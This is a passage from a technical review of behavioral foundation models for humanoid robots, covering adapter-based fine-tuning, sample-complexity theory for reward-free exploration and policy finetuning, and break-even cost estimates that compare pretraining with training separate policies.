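The researchers also tested two specialist models, PMT, a motion tracker for terrain, and HDMI, which learns to handle objects from human videos. PMT's average body position error on the terrain test was 1.71 m, compared with 0.82 m for the unadapted base model and 0.04 m for Ada-BFM. With HDMI, the box was on average 0.52 m from its intended position, compared with 0.56 m for the base model and 0.24 m for Ada-BFM. These comparisons are weaker than they could have been because the researchers used the specialists' public versions and did not retrain them on these motions. PMT most likely did worse than the base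 model, which was pretrained on flat ground, because the test doesn't suit it.

*ViBe* (Krishna, Venkatesan and colleagues, 2026), a third specialist, adds vision to SONIC, another motion tracker, through a frozen image encoder and rank-16 LoRA adapters that start at zero. It trains a separate policy for each task, in under two days. On walking over curbs, parkour, carrying objects and dodgeball, these policies reached 90% to 96% of the performance of policies given exact scene information instead of camera images. The recorded motion for dodgeball is a standing pose, so the robot had to learn from the reward when and how to dodge, and it sometimes dodged the thrower's head. In Ada-BFM's terrain test, however, the public version of ViBe had an average body error of 0.26 m, six times Ada-BFM's.

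Training from scratch can also succeed when the task is simple. It reached 81% to 98% on three of Vainshtein and colleagues' five tasks. *Efficient Morphology-Aware Policy Transfer to New Embodiments* (2025), which adapts a walking policy to new robot bodies, reports that training from scratch worked surprisingly well on flat ground. On harder terrain and around obstacles, most of the adaptation methods outperformed it after five million samples.

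For terrain, the lack of a strong task-specific policy for comparison hardly matters by this measure of success, because no policy could beat Ada-BFM by more than 0.9 percentage points. For boxes, a task-specific policy could be up to 34 points better, so the share of the gap that Ada-BFM closed is unknown.

### Keeping the old skills

A robot that learns to climb stairs should still be able to walk and gesture. The test for this used held-out motions on flat ground, with the adapters left on. The base model had succeeded on 97.2% of those motions. The table shows how much each method learned and retained.

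| Method | Average body error on terrain | Average box position error | Old motions after terrain training | Old motions after box training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.82 m | 0.56 m | 97.2% | 97.2% |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.10 m | 0.54 m | 73.4% | 40.8% |
| Output layer only | 0.15 m | 0.55 m | 87.5% | 46.5% |
| LoRA | 0.06 m | 0.57 m | 84.9% | 35.1% |
| Task tokens | 0.09 m | 0.45 m | 93.6% | 92.9% |
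| Ada-BFM | 0.04 m | 0.24 m | 94.4% | 89.3% |

On the box task, policies trained with full fine-tuning, output-layer training or LoRA all lost more than half of their old motions, even though they barely learned to move the box. Freezing most of the network did not prevent this. Training only the output layer still changed every old motion, because they all depend on that layer. Task tokens and Ada-BFM leave all the original weights unchanged and add new information through a separate path.

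*Ada-BFM* does not make clear whether or how the fully fine-tuned and LoRA versions received the depth images, so the comparison may reflect a difference in inputs as well as in method. But Ada-BFM succeeded with 46.9% of the boxes even without depth images, so vision can't account for its whole advantage.

Ada-BFM's performance dropped most on stunts such as flips and rolls and on unusual movements such as crawling. The researchers suggest this is because the adapter's training included few such movements and because the camera's view is unfamiliar when the robot is upside down or close to the floor.

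A user who can tell when the robot needs its old skills can avoid losing them by switching back to the base model. Setting both gates to zero, removing a LoRA correction or task token, or reloading the original weights after full fine-tuning restores the base model exactly. Retention matters more when the robot has to mix old and new skills without a signal to switch, for instance when climbing a step while waving.

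These rankings may not hold for other kinds of models. *HuGe* (2026) compares adaptation methods for humanoid models that take images and language instructions. Full fine-tuning beat LoRA by 19 to 39 percentage points, and *HuGe* suggests that LoRA restricts changes to the weights too much when a vision-language model must learn to produce robot actions. A motion tracker already produces robot actions, which may be why a smaller change was enough on terrain.

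### Preparing for objects, terrain and changed dynamics

Developers can also supply the missing ability before they know the reward. In *I-BFM* (2026), a humanoid explores an environment with objects during reward-free pretraining, with the help of recordings of people handling objects. Given a reward, the humanoid can then carry, push or kick objects without training for each task. *P-BFM* (2026) does something similar for terrain, using a policy that perceives the ground. The variety of recorded motions and terrains in pretraining still limits what the robot can do. Adaptation stays quick for every later task, but the developer has to guess which objects and terrains will matter.

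The environment's dynamics can change even when the task and the inputs stay the same, for example if the wind turns or the floor becomes slippery. Grigsby and colleagues found that a BFM trained in varied environments tends to compromise between them. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* (Bobrin, Zisman et al., 2025) shows how this happens in FB. Suppose the only open door is on the left in half of the training layouts and on the right in the others, and the agent can't see which. If getting through is worth 10 and hitting a wall is worth 0, FB learns an average value of 5 for both directions, so it ranks them equally even though only one is right in each layout.

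Belief-FB first lets the robot explore the new environment at random for about one episode, without rewards. A transformer summarizes the recorded transitions as a vector that describes the dynamics, and the forward network F receives this vector along with the task vector z. A second version, Rotation-FB, also changes pretraining by sampling task vectors close to the dynamics vector, so that environments that behave differently use different regions of the task-vector space. Neither version updates any weights at test time.

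Bobrin and colleagues trained a simulated ant to walk in 16 wind directions and tested it in four new ones. In the new winds, plain FB scored 250, Belief-FB 550 and Rotation-FB 640. Another model was given a label for each training wind instead of inferring it. It scored 780 in the training winds but only 50 in the new ones, because the labels contained no information about how similar the winds were. The inferred vectors formed a circle that matched the wind directions, including the new ones.

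The method needs varied dynamics in the pretraining data. In mazes, performance improved quickly up to about 25 training layouts and then levelled off. The method also needs an informative test episode. Recordings shorter than one 100-step episode gave poor results, and Bobrin and colleagues warn that random exploration could fail in more complex environments. For example, a humanoid that falls after two random steps would learn little about how slippery the floor is.

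## What theory says about learning for every reward and then fine-tuning

The fine-tuning experiments each tested a few robots and tasks. Theorists ask how much interaction any agent needs, in the worst case, to learn good behavior for one reward or for every reward, and how much a head start helps. They measure interaction by *sample complexity*, the number of episodes an agent needs to find, with high probability, a policy whose return is within ε of the best possible. They prove an upper bound by giving an algorithm that succeeds with that many episodes, and a lower bound by showing that no algorithm can succeed with fewer in the hardest environments.

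Most of the theorems concern *tabular* environments, which have S states and A actions, and in which experience of one state gives no information about another. An episode lasts H steps, and each step gives a reward between 0 and 1. The number of episodes needed usually grows as 1/ε², where ε is the permitted loss, so halving ε requires four times as many episodes.

### Data for one reward and for every reward

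Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that explores without seeing any reward. It then receives a reward function and has to find a good policy from its recorded data alone. Their method works as follows:

1. For each state and time step, the agent invents a reward for being in that state at that time, and learns policies that get there.
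2. It runs a random mixture of these policies, trying random actions in the states they reach, and records the transitions.
3. It estimates the probability of each transition from the recordings.
4. When a real reward arrives, it uses the estimated probabilities to calculate a policy.

The agent can ignore states that are almost impossible to reach. If even the best policy for reaching a state gets there only once in a million episodes, a reward in that state would hardly change any policy's return.

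The number of episodes needed to cover all possible rewards grows as S²A, compared with SA for a single reward known in advance. With 100 states and 4 actions, and ignoring constants and the factors for H and ε, one reward takes 400 units of data and all possible rewards take 40,000. Collecting separately for each reward takes less data if there are fewer than 100 rewards.

Intuitively, the extra factor of S arises because an unknown reward could make any next state valuable. The agent therefore has to know the probability of each next state, which takes S numbers for each state and action. For one reward, it mainly needs to know the average value of the next state, which is one number for each state and action.

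Jin and colleagues proved that no method can avoid the S², but their upper bound grew as H⁵ and their lower bound as H². *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026) closed this gap for environments whose transition probabilities can change during an episode. Up to constants and logarithms, learning for every reward in these environments requires S²AH³/ε² episodes, S times the SAH³/ε² that is enough for one reward.

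These theorems cover how much data the agent needs, but not how much computation. In step 4, the agent has to calculate a new policy for every reward. This is closer to training TD3 offline on ExORL data labeled with a task's rewards than to using a BFM, which has to learn its policies before it is given any reward. The theorems support collecting one dataset for many tasks, but they don't show that one network can learn all the policies.

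### A limited number of tasks

Few users need a policy for every possible reward. *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and Singla, 2020) therefore studies an agent that explores without rewards and then has to solve N tasks. Its algorithm, UCBZero, is ordinary Q-learning with the reward set to zero and a bonus for actions the agent has seldom tried. Once the agent has explored enough, the algorithm replays the same transitions for each task with that task's rewards.

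UCBZero needs at most about log(N)·SAH⁵/ε² episodes, and Zhang and colleagues prove that any algorithm needs at least about log(N)·SAH²/ε². The log(N) factor arises because more tasks create more chances for unlucky samples to mislead the agent. Suppose an action gives a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, and the agent has tried it ten times. The chance that all ten tries gave 0, making the action look worthless, is about 1 in 1,000. Among 1,000 tasks with independent rewards, this will happen in about one on average. Doubling the number of tasks doubles the expected number of such errors, and one more try of the action in each task halves it again.

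The table continues the example with 100 states and 4 actions, again leaving out constants and the factors for H and ε.

| What the agent has to learn | Growth in data | Units of data |
|---|---|---|
| One reward | SA | 400 |
| 1,000 rewards, with separate data for each | 1,000 × SA | 400,000 |
| 1,000 rewards, with shared data | log(1,000) × SA | 2,800 |
| Every reward | S²A | 40,000 |

In Zhang and colleagues' setting, the agent sees only noisy samples of each task's reward, so no finite dataset would be enough for an unlimited number of tasks. Jin and colleagues' guarantee covers any number of tasks because their agent is given the reward function itself. Jin and colleagues' setting applies to a simulated robot whose reward is a formula, while a robot that depends on people's ratings is closer to Zhang and colleagues' setting.

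A BFM is trained for infinitely many rewards, but all of them are weighted sums of its features. If each of 50 weights can take 100 values, there are 100⁵⁰ possible rewards, the natural logarithm of which is about 230. By this argument, the extra data needed to prepare for these rewards depends on the number of features, not the number of states. That means much less data if the environment has millions of states, but it doesn't help with rewards that the features can't express.

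Ridel and Cohen use "reward-agnostic exploration" more narrowly than BFM researchers do, for the case where the reward comes from a limited set. Their algorithm needs about SAH³/ε² + S²AH⁴/ε episodes. The first term matches the requirement for one reward, but it is the larger term only when ε, the permitted loss, is below 1/(SH). With 100 states and 50 steps, that threshold is 0.0002, on returns that can reach 50. At any realistic accuracy, the bound doesn't establish that limiting the set of rewards reduces the number of episodes needed by a factor of S.

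### Environments that are linear in known features

Tabular bounds can't predict how much data a humanoid needs. If each of the 358 numbers in HumEnv's state could take only two values, there would already be more than 10¹⁰⁷ states. Theorists therefore also study *linear Markov decision processes*, in which d known features φ(s, a) determine both the rewards and the transitions:

r(s, a) = φ(s, a)·θ

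P(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a)·μ(s′)

The agent knows φ but not θ or μ. The number of states can be infinite, because experience in one state carries over to others with similar features.

The algorithm in *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues, 2022) prepares for every linear reward with about d²H⁵/ε² episodes, improving on the d³ in earlier work such as *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020). The paper also proves that learning for a single known reward can take d²H²/ε² episodes. Both grow as d², so preparing for every reward doesn't add a factor of d the way it adds a factor of S in the tabular case.

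Wagenmaker and colleagues acknowledge that their title's claim holds only up to factors of the episode length, H. The two bounds differ by a factor of H³, which is 125,000 for a 50-step episode, but the researchers expect better proofs to close this gap.

Preparing for every reward can still take a lot of data despite this result. A tabular environment is a linear one with d = SA, so the earlier example has 400 features and d² is 160,000. That is more than the 40,000 units needed for every reward in the tabular analysis, and far more than the 400 needed for one. The d² lower bound comes from harder linear environments, where knowing the reward doesn't help much because the agent has to explore in every direction anyway. Knowing the reward can still help a great deal in easier environments.

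BFMs don't meet the assumption about transitions. In a linear Markov decision process, the expected value of the next state is a weighted sum of the features, whatever the reward. Wagenmaker and colleagues can therefore handle even a nonlinear reward, as long as the agent can look it up for every state and action, because the Q-function is just the immediate reward plus a weighted sum of the features. A BFM's features may express a reward well without also expressing future values as a weighted sum, and practical FB models have too few dimensions to predict future states exactly.

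### When a starting policy saves samples

*Policy Finetuning* (Xie, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) studies how much a starting policy reduces the number of episodes an agent needs to learn. It measures the starting policy's quality by comparing how likely the best policy and the starting policy are to visit each state-action pair at each step. C* is the largest ratio of the best policy's probability to the starting policy's.

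The agent can follow the starting policy, record what happens, and learn offline from the recordings, which takes about H³SC*/ε² episodes. Or it can ignore the policy and learn from scratch in about H³SA/ε² episodes. Xie and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, no algorithm can do better than the smaller of these, up to constant and logarithmic factors, even if it combines the starting policy with exploration.

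The proof uses environments where the starting policy narrows down the choice of actions. Suppose there are ten actions in each state, and the policy picks at random from three that include the best. The agent then has to test only those three, which takes 70% fewer episodes, even if the starting policy itself earns a low return.

A zero-shot policy, by contrast, usually picks one action in each state. If that action differs from the best policy's in any state the best policy visits, C* is infinite. The theorem then doesn't guarantee any saving, even if the zero-shot policy earns 95% of the best return. Adding random noise to the actions makes C* finite but possibly enormous. For example, if a robot has to make 20 correct choices in a row and gets each one right half the time, it completes the sequence about once in a million attempts.

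*Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (2025) applies the same reasoning to policies pretrained by imitation. If the policy rarely tries an action it needs in order to improve, fine-tuning may take many samples to find that action. The paper therefore looks for pretraining that keeps a wide range of the demonstrator's actions without lowering the initial score. With a BFM, a user could also widen the range by first running policies for several task vectors instead of only the one found by regression.

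Combining a policy with exploration does help if the policy is good for only part of an episode. A zero-shot policy might walk to a box reliably but have no idea how to lift it. Xie and colleagues' hybrid algorithm follows the starting policy for the first h steps, explores from there to learn the rest, and then improves the first part offline. For small ε, it needs about

[H²hSC + (H − h)³SAC²] / ε²

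episodes, where C is the coverage ratio for the first h steps. With 100 steps, of which the policy covers 90, 20 actions and C = 2, this is less than a tenth of the H³SA/ε² for learning from scratch. The saving shrinks quickly as the unfamiliar part gets longer.

### Filling the gaps in old data

A user may have an old dataset instead of a good policy. *Reward-agnostic Fine-tuning* (Li, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) describes a three-stage algorithm for this case. It first estimates how often different policies would visit each state. It then collects new data, partly by repeating the behavior in the dataset and partly by exploring what the dataset misses. Finally, it learns a policy offline from the combined data, and only this stage requires the reward.

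Let σ be the share of the best policy's visits that the old data fail to cover. The number of new episodes has to be at least about

H³SA · min(Hσ, 1) / ε²

The factor min(Hσ, 1) is the fraction of the usual online requirement that remains. In a 50-step episode, the requirement falls to 5% if the old data miss 0.1% of the visits, and to half if they miss 1%. If they miss 2% or more, this bound gives no saving in new episodes. For the Control Suite's 1,000-step episodes, the saving would disappear at 0.1%. The old and new data together also have to be large enough to learn the parts that the old data do cover.

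The proof is for tabular environments and assumes that both datasets exceed a minimum size. Still, exploring this way is a sensible use of interaction when a BFM's dataset has a gap. Because the exploration uses no reward, the new transitions could also serve later tasks, whereas data from fine-tuning for one task mostly cover what that task needs.

Related results suggest that old data can help more than this, or at least do little harm. *Augmenting Online RL with Offline Data is All You Need* (2025) cites an analysis in which good coverage reduces the growth from 1/ε² to 1/ε^(8/5) if the number of online samples is not large. At ε = 0.01, this is a reduction from 10,000 to about 1,600. *On The Statistical Complexity of Offline Decision-Making* (2025) gives a guarantee that matches the ordinary online guarantee when the old data are poor.

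### Starting from pretrained values

Fine-tuning a BFM usually starts with a pretrained critic as well as a policy. Li and Zhang (2026), in *Provably Efficient Offline-to-Online Value Adaptation with General Function Approximation*, proved that in the worst case, even an accurate critic may not reduce the number of episodes needed. Suppose all its estimates are within 5 points of the true optimal values, and the user wants a policy that scores within a small fraction of a point of optimal per episode. The critic may give two actions the same value although one is better by several points, so the agent has to try them to find out which. In the hardest linear environments, this takes as many episodes as learning without the critic, up to constant and logarithmic factors.

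Their measure is the average loss over all practice episodes, so it includes losses from exploring. OpTI-BFM's regret bound looks more favorable because it measures regret against the zero-shot policy rather than the best policy for the task.

Li and Zhang can prove a saving if the critic's errors are large but rare. They assume that each estimate is either exactly right or wrong by at least β, and that at any given step, every policy has at most a probability ρ of being in a state and action with a wrong estimate. Their algorithm uses the agent's own experience to keep lower and upper bounds on the value of each action. If both bounds are within β/2 of the pretrained estimate, the estimate can't be wrong by β, so it must be right. The agent then uses the estimate, and otherwise it explores.

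Suppose the pretrained estimate is 50 and β is 20. Once the agent has enough experience to place the true value between 44 and 57, it can accept 50 as exact. The number of episodes falls to about ε/β + ρ times the bound for learning from scratch, which is a tenth of that bound if ε is 1 and ρ is 5%.

In a small linear environment, the algorithm reduced the total loss during learning by 15.6% compared with the same kind of algorithm without a pretrained critic. On AntMaze, a version with neural networks matched or outperformed the other methods tested.

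A neural critic usually has small errors everywhere, which violates the assumption. Li and Zhang allow for additional errors of up to τ, but their bound on the average loss then includes a term of about Hτ that more training doesn't remove. With H = 50 steps and τ = 0.1, this term is about 5 points per episode.

In one of their examples, the features can't fully express the reward, as in a BFM. If the residual reward is large in a few rarely visited states and zero elsewhere, the critic's errors are also confined to those states. But this critic uses the true value of everything that happens afterwards. A BFM's critic adds up the projected reward over all future steps, so its errors spread to earlier states and can grow large, as in the four-state example above. A small or localized residual reward therefore doesn't ensure that the pretrained critic is wrong in only a few states.

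### Few samples but many gradient steps

*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) counts interactions separately from computation, because an agent can have enough data and still take a long time to learn from them. It measures computation by the number of times the algorithm samples from the pretrained policy.

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that fine-tuning can be very slow even when the pretrained model often gives the best response. The paper studies language models, treating each complete response as a single action. In its example, the pretrained model gives the best response at least one time in six, so a user could find it by sampling a few responses and picking the one with the highest reward. Yet REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, can need a number of updates that grows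 exponentially with 1/√ε. More data wouldn't help, because this holds even with exact gradients.

A good response can crowd out the best one. Suppose the best response earns 1 and has a probability of 0.2, a nearly-best response earns 0.9 and has a probability of 0.6, and a useless response earns 0 and has a probability of 0.2. The average reward is 0.74. REINFORCE changes each response's score in proportion to its probability times its advantage over this average, which is 0.2 × 0.26 = 0.052 for the best response and 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.096 for the nearly-best one. The average reward rises, but the best response becomes less likely relative to the nearly-best one. In Huang and colleagues' construction, the best response's probability becomes so small that learning almost stops.

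A penalty for moving away from the pretrained model doesn't solve this, because a strong penalty keeps the model from improving enough and a weak one takes effect only after the model has almost stopped giving the best response. Huang and colleagues instead penalize moving away from the most recent policy, and they reset this reference regularly. Each round then makes a small, safe improvement, and over many rounds these can add up to a large one. They prove that, if the model's features stay frozen, the number of samples and updates that several algorithms of this kind need depends on how often the original model gives the best response.

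These bounds don't directly apply to a robot, which chooses a long sequence of continuous actions. But they are relevant to Sikchi and colleagues' suggestion of penalizing changes to the policy when fine-tuning a humanoid. If the best policy is far from the zero-shot one, a penalty measured from the zero-shot policy could prevent the early drop but also keep the robot from ever reaching the best policy. A natural alternative to test is measuring the penalty from the latest policy that performs well.

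## Counting the cost and the number of tasks that repays pretraining

Bounds on episodes leave out much of what a developer pays for, including computing time, reward labels and staff. Three costs determine whether a BFM is cheaper than separate policies. P is the cost of pretraining the BFM once. A is the cost of adapting it to one task, including reward labels, task-vector inference, and any search or fine-tuning. S is the cost of training a policy from scratch until it performs as well as the adapted BFM.

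For N tasks, the BFM costs P + NA and the separate policies cost NS. The two are equal at the *break-even number of tasks*:

N = P / (S − A)

If A is as large as S, no such number exists, because no task saves anything to pay back P.

Take a BFM whose pretraining costs as much as ten from-scratch runs, so that P = 10S:

| Adaptation cost per task | Break-even number of tasks | Total for 100 tasks |
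|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10S |
| S/2.25 | 18 | 54S |
| 0.9S | 100 | 100S |
| S | None | 110S |

The second row uses the 2.25-fold gain in sample efficiency that Zheng and colleagues measured when they fine-tuned policies from one-step FB. Pretraining still saves training overall, but it breaks even at 18 tasks instead of 10. The later saving is also smaller, because the average training per task never falls below 44% of S, whereas with free adaptation it keeps falling towards zero as N grows.

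A user who fine-tunes only when the zero-shot policy is inadequate breaks even after fewer tasks. If three quarters of the tasks need no fine-tuning, adaptation averages S/9 per task, and the BFM requires less total training than separate task-specific policies from the twelfth task onward.

S is easy to overstate because it should include only the training needed to match the zero-shot policy's performance. FB-CPR's zero-shot policies reach 61% of the score of fully trained TD3 agents. If TD3 passes that score a fifth of the way through its training, S should be a fifth of a full run, and breaking even takes five times as many tasks. A full run is the right comparison only for someone who needs the full score, and A must then include the fine-tuning needed to reach it.

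### Published pretraining costs

Developers report the cost of pretraining in different units:

| Model | Pretraining | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| FB | Offline, for one robot | 4 to 6 GPU-hours |
| Conservative FB, such as VC-FB | Offline, for one robot | 12 GPU-hours |
| FB with memory | Offline, for one robot | 20 GPU-hours |
| FB-CPR | Online, simulated humanoid | 30 million steps, 3 million updates |
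| BFM-Zero | Online, simulated Unitree G1 | 192 million steps, 3 million updates |
| ScaleBFM | Motion tracking, simulated Unitree G1 | 745 billion steps on 64 GPUs |

The first three rows allow the cleanest calculation and come from Jeen, who used Nvidia A100 GPUs. Plain FB and a single-task agent both took about 4 hours in the same experiments, so P equals S, and FB saves computing time from the second task onwards if its zero-shot policies are good enough. The conservative variants break even at three tasks. If fine-tuning took 1/2.25 of the single-task time, FB would still save time from the second task, and the conservative variants from the sixth. These last two estimates are rough because Zheng and colleagues measured the 2.25 ratio in online steps on other tasks.

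These hours exclude the time spent collecting the data. This is fair when both agents learn offline from the same recordings. An agent that trains online doesn't need the recordings, so in that comparison P should include the time spent on the exploration that produced them.

FB-CPR also breaks even almost immediately when measured in steps. Tirinzoni and colleagues gave each TD3 agent 30 million steps, the same number as FB-CPR. One TD3 run for each of the 45 rewards and 50 goal poses takes 2.85 billion steps in total. TD3's reported scores are the best of five runs, so reproducing them would take about 150 million steps per task.

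Even with equal numbers of steps and updates, computing time can differ, because an FB-CPR update trains several more networks than a TD3 update. FB-CPR also needs motion-capture data, which Tirinzoni and colleagues call expensive. They used an existing collection, but a developer might find no suitable data for an unusual body.

Li and colleagues give no GPU-hours for BFM-Zero, but a rough estimate is possible from the model's size and the amount of training. Training a neural network takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each example. BFM-Zero has 440.5 million parameters and was trained for 3 million updates on batches of 1,024 examples, which comes to about 8 × 10¹⁸ operations. A GPU that sustains 50 trillion operations a second would need about 45 hours. The true figure is probably higher, perhaps double, because the estimate leaves out the simulator, the slowly updated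 copies of the networks, and the extra passes through the critics that train the actor.

ScaleBFM, the motion-tracking model by Zeng and colleagues, was trained for far more steps. At 50 actions a second, its 745 billion steps amount to more than 470 years of movement. If each of the 64 GPUs handled 50,000 steps a second, including the updates, the run would take 65 hours, or about 4,100 GPU-hours. That speed is an assumption, so the estimate could easily be several times too high or too low.

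All these figures are for one successful run. To find good settings for ScaleBFM, Zeng and colleagues tried three values each for the number of GPUs and the length of each stretch of practice. If they ran all nine combinations, those experiments took about 3.4 trillion steps, more than four times as many as the final run. Later developers can copy the settings, so it would be unfair to count the whole search against one model. But anyone building the first BFM for a new kind of robot should expect several failed attempts.

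### Spending more on pretraining to adapt less

P and A are not independent. Tirinzoni and colleagues enlarged FB-CPR from 25 million to 288 million parameters, which raised its zero-shot score from 61% to 72% of TD3's. That closes more than a quarter of the gap to TD3 for every later task without any fine-tuning.

Extra pretraining is worthwhile if the number of tasks exceeds the extra pretraining cost divided by the resulting saving per task. Suppose pretraining costs P = 10S, where S is the cost of training one policy from scratch, and fine-tuning costs A = S/2.25 per task. If doubling the pretraining budget halves the cost of fine-tuning, the break-even point against training from scratch rises from 18 tasks to 26. The extra pretraining therefore raises the total cost for a developer with only 20 tasks, but beyond 45 tasks the BFM with more pretraining has the lower total cost.

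Larger models don't always help this much. Li and colleagues found that enlarging BFM-Zero improved performance on reward tasks only mildly. In Zeng and colleagues' experiments, a transformer with 3 million parameters already matched or beat a conventional network with almost 12 million, and enlarging the transformer further helped less and less. Tripling the number of recorded motions from a single collection helped very little, because the new motions resembled those already there, but adding other collections improved tracking of motions from new sources.

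### Training from scratch in fast simulators

The time needed to train a policy from scratch for each task has fallen quickly. HumanoidBench is a set of simulated tasks for a humanoid with dexterous hands, many of which the best algorithms had failed to solve in 48 hours. *FastTD3* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) solved a range of them in under 3 hours each on one A100. The method is ordinary TD3 with many parallel simulations, batches of 32,768 transitions, carefully tuned settings, and a critic that predicts the distribution of returns instead of only the average.

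*FastDSAC* (2026) describes a successor to FastTD3 that performs better but takes about 10% longer to train. Training on nine humanoid and robotics tasks took 22.3 hours in total on one RTX 4090, compared with 20.2 hours for FastTD3. That is about two and a half hours per task for FastDSAC. Some policies train much faster. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025), a walking policy that controls all of a humanoid's joints trained in 15 minutes, also on one RTX 4090. The training included rough terrain, random pushes and varied dynamics so that the policy would work on a physical robot.

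With S between 15 minutes and 3 hours, the estimate of 45 GPU-hours for BFM-Zero gives the following break-even numbers:

| From-scratch time per task | Zero-shot policies only | Fine-tuning at S/2.25 per task |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 15 tasks | 27 tasks |
| 15 minutes | 180 tasks | 324 tasks |

If pretraining took 90 GPU-hours, all four numbers would double. The GPU-hours are only roughly comparable, because an RTX 4090 and an A100 do different amounts of work in an hour, and the HumanoidBench simulator also used 16 CPU cores. The tasks differ too. BFM-Zero's rewards include sitting, crouching and walking with raised arms, and nobody has measured how long FastTD3 would take to match BFM-Zero's scores on them. The numbers in the table are therefore only order-of-magnitude estimates.

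By the same arithmetic, ScaleBFM's pretraining, at 4,100 GPU-hours, took as much compute as training 16,000 walking policies. But its training data contained 184,206 recorded motions, and training a separate policy for each one, at 15 GPU-minutes apiece, would take 46,000 GPU-hours. For a developer who wanted all of those motions, pretraining would take about a tenth of the compute. Few people want them all, but someone animating a crowd or controlling a robot by copying a person's movements can't list in advance which ones they will need.

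Faster simulators speed up pretraining as well as the training of separate policies, so they won't necessarily make pretraining pointless. BFM-Zero, for example, took its parallel simulation and large memory of past transitions from FastTD3. If P and S both fall by a factor of 16 and inference stays negligible, the break-even number of tasks doesn't change. Faster simulation favors separate policies only if it reduces S by a larger factor than P. It also reduces the amount of money at stake, so other factors, such as people's time, matter more.

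For harder tasks, S may be very large. The adapters in *Ada-BFM* took 28 GPU-hours for terrain and 152 for boxes. Training from scratch with the same setup mostly failed, so the number of GPU-hours it would need to match the adapters is unknown. If it needed ten times as many as the terrain adapter, each such adaptation would save about 250 GPU-hours, and 16 or 17 of them would offset the assumed 4,100 GPU-hours of pretraining.

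### How the unit changes the answer

Two methods that use the same number of steps can differ enormously in computing time. At the speeds Sikchi and colleagues report, 200 episodes of 1,000 steps take about 4 hours with ReLA and a minute and a half with LoLA. If training a policy from scratch takes 3 hours, ReLA would never make up for the GPU-hours used in pretraining, while LoLA would do so after almost as few tasks as the zero-shot policy. Yet ReLA's 200,000 steps are a tiny fraction of an ordinary from-scratch run. The speeds come from different hardware and robots, so the comparison with 3 hours is loose, but the 157-fold difference between the two methods is too large to ignore.

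Developers can also trade longer training time for fewer steps. Seo and colleagues found that more updates per step tended to reduce the number of steps that FastTD3 needed, but increased the training time. This could be worthwhile on a physical robot, where movement is slow and causes wear, but it often isn't in a simulator that produces thousands of steps at once.

A "step" can mean one step of a single simulation or one step of many simulations running in parallel. *FastDSAC* lists 250,000 steps for a balancing task. If each of these advances 128 simulations at once, which is at the low end of the range Seo and colleagues use, the total is 32 million individual steps. Comparing the 250,000 directly with BFM-Zero's 192 million could therefore be wrong by a factor of 128.

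Search can take more steps than the pretraining it builds on. If each candidate ran for one 500-step episode, a single CEM search with BFM-Zero took about 10 million steps, or 5% of pretraining. The 60 searches that Li and colleagues ran for each task, mostly to compare settings, would add up to 614 million steps, more than three times as many as pretraining. A user who already knew good settings would need only one search, but even that would save steps only on tasks that take more than 10 million steps to learn from scratch.

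The BFM's advantage is clearest when counting reward labels, because pretraining uses none. P is then zero, and the BFM saves labels from the first task if adapting it takes fewer than training from scratch. The table shows how long a person would need to provide the labels at two seconds each.

| Method | Labels per task | Labelling time |
|---|---|---|
| OpTI-BFM | 5,000 | 3 hours |
| Regression on the Control Suite | 50,000 | 28 hours |
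| ReLA or LoLA for 200 episodes | 200,000 | 111 hours |
| Regression with BFM-Zero | 400,000 | 222 hours |
| Fine-tuning for a million steps | 1 million | 556 hours |
| TD3 on the humanoid | 30 million | 16,700 hours |

A reward formula can label 30 million states automatically. If the reward depends on human judgments, labeling them all by hand is impractical, but a network trained on a few thousand judgments can label the rest. An agent trained from scratch can also use such a network, which removes most of the BFM's advantage. However, that agent will train for millions of steps on the network's rewards and may learn to exploit its mistakes.

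### Revised rewards count as new tasks

N is the number of reward functions for which someone needs a policy, not the number of things the robot will eventually do. Seo and colleagues point out that designing a reward often takes several rounds of adjustment and retraining. In their experiments, PPO learned a natural walk with a reward that other researchers had tuned for it, but FastTD3 made the robot jerk its arms so abruptly that the policy was unusable. Stronger penalties gave FastTD3 a smooth gait, but when they trained PPO with the new reward, the robot walked too slowly. Changing the learning algorithm alone required a different reward, and the total return did not reveal the problem.

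Suppose every task needs five versions of its reward, and P is again 10S. Training from scratch each time costs 5S per finished task. A BFM user has three choices:

- With zero-shot policies for all five versions, the BFM breaks even after 2 finished tasks.
- With zero-shot policies for the four drafts and fine-tuning only for the final version, it becomes cheaper at the third task.
- With fine-tuning for every version, it becomes cheaper at the fourth.

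The second choice gives most of the benefit of both approaches, because the designer tests draft rewards in seconds and trains only once the reward looks right.

However, zero-shot tests may not expose every flaw in a draft reward. FB-CPR's policies resemble human movement even when the reward doesn't require it. A reward that doesn't penalize flailing arms could therefore work well in every zero-shot test but lead to flailing after fine-tuning. The designer would then have to revise the reward and fine-tune again, which takes more compute than another zero-shot test. Short fine-tuning runs on a draft reward would catch some of these problems earlier.

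Developers also can't test every kind of revision with a BFM. Its features usually describe states, so a penalty for abrupt changes in the motor commands may have no good equivalent among the task vectors. BFM-Zero includes such a penalty in pretraining, along with others for slipping feet, badly angled feet and joints near their limits. Without these penalties, its scores in simulation were similar or slightly better, but the real robot became highly unstable. A developer who discovers on hardware that one of the penalties is wrong may have to pretrain again, which adds another P instead of another S.

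Separate training can also speed up revisions by continuing from the previous policy when the new reward differs only slightly, or by training several versions at once on different GPUs. Five versions trained one after another take 75 minutes if each run takes 15 minutes, but 15 hours if each takes 3 hours. A designer who has to wait overnight for results will probably try fewer ideas, which may be the largest loss even though it doesn't appear in a count of GPU-hours.

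### One vector or a full set of weights

Each adapted policy also has to be stored. BFM-Zero's task vector has 256 numbers, its actor has 31.9 million parameters, and the whole model, including the critics, has 440.5 million. At four bytes per number, the sizes are:

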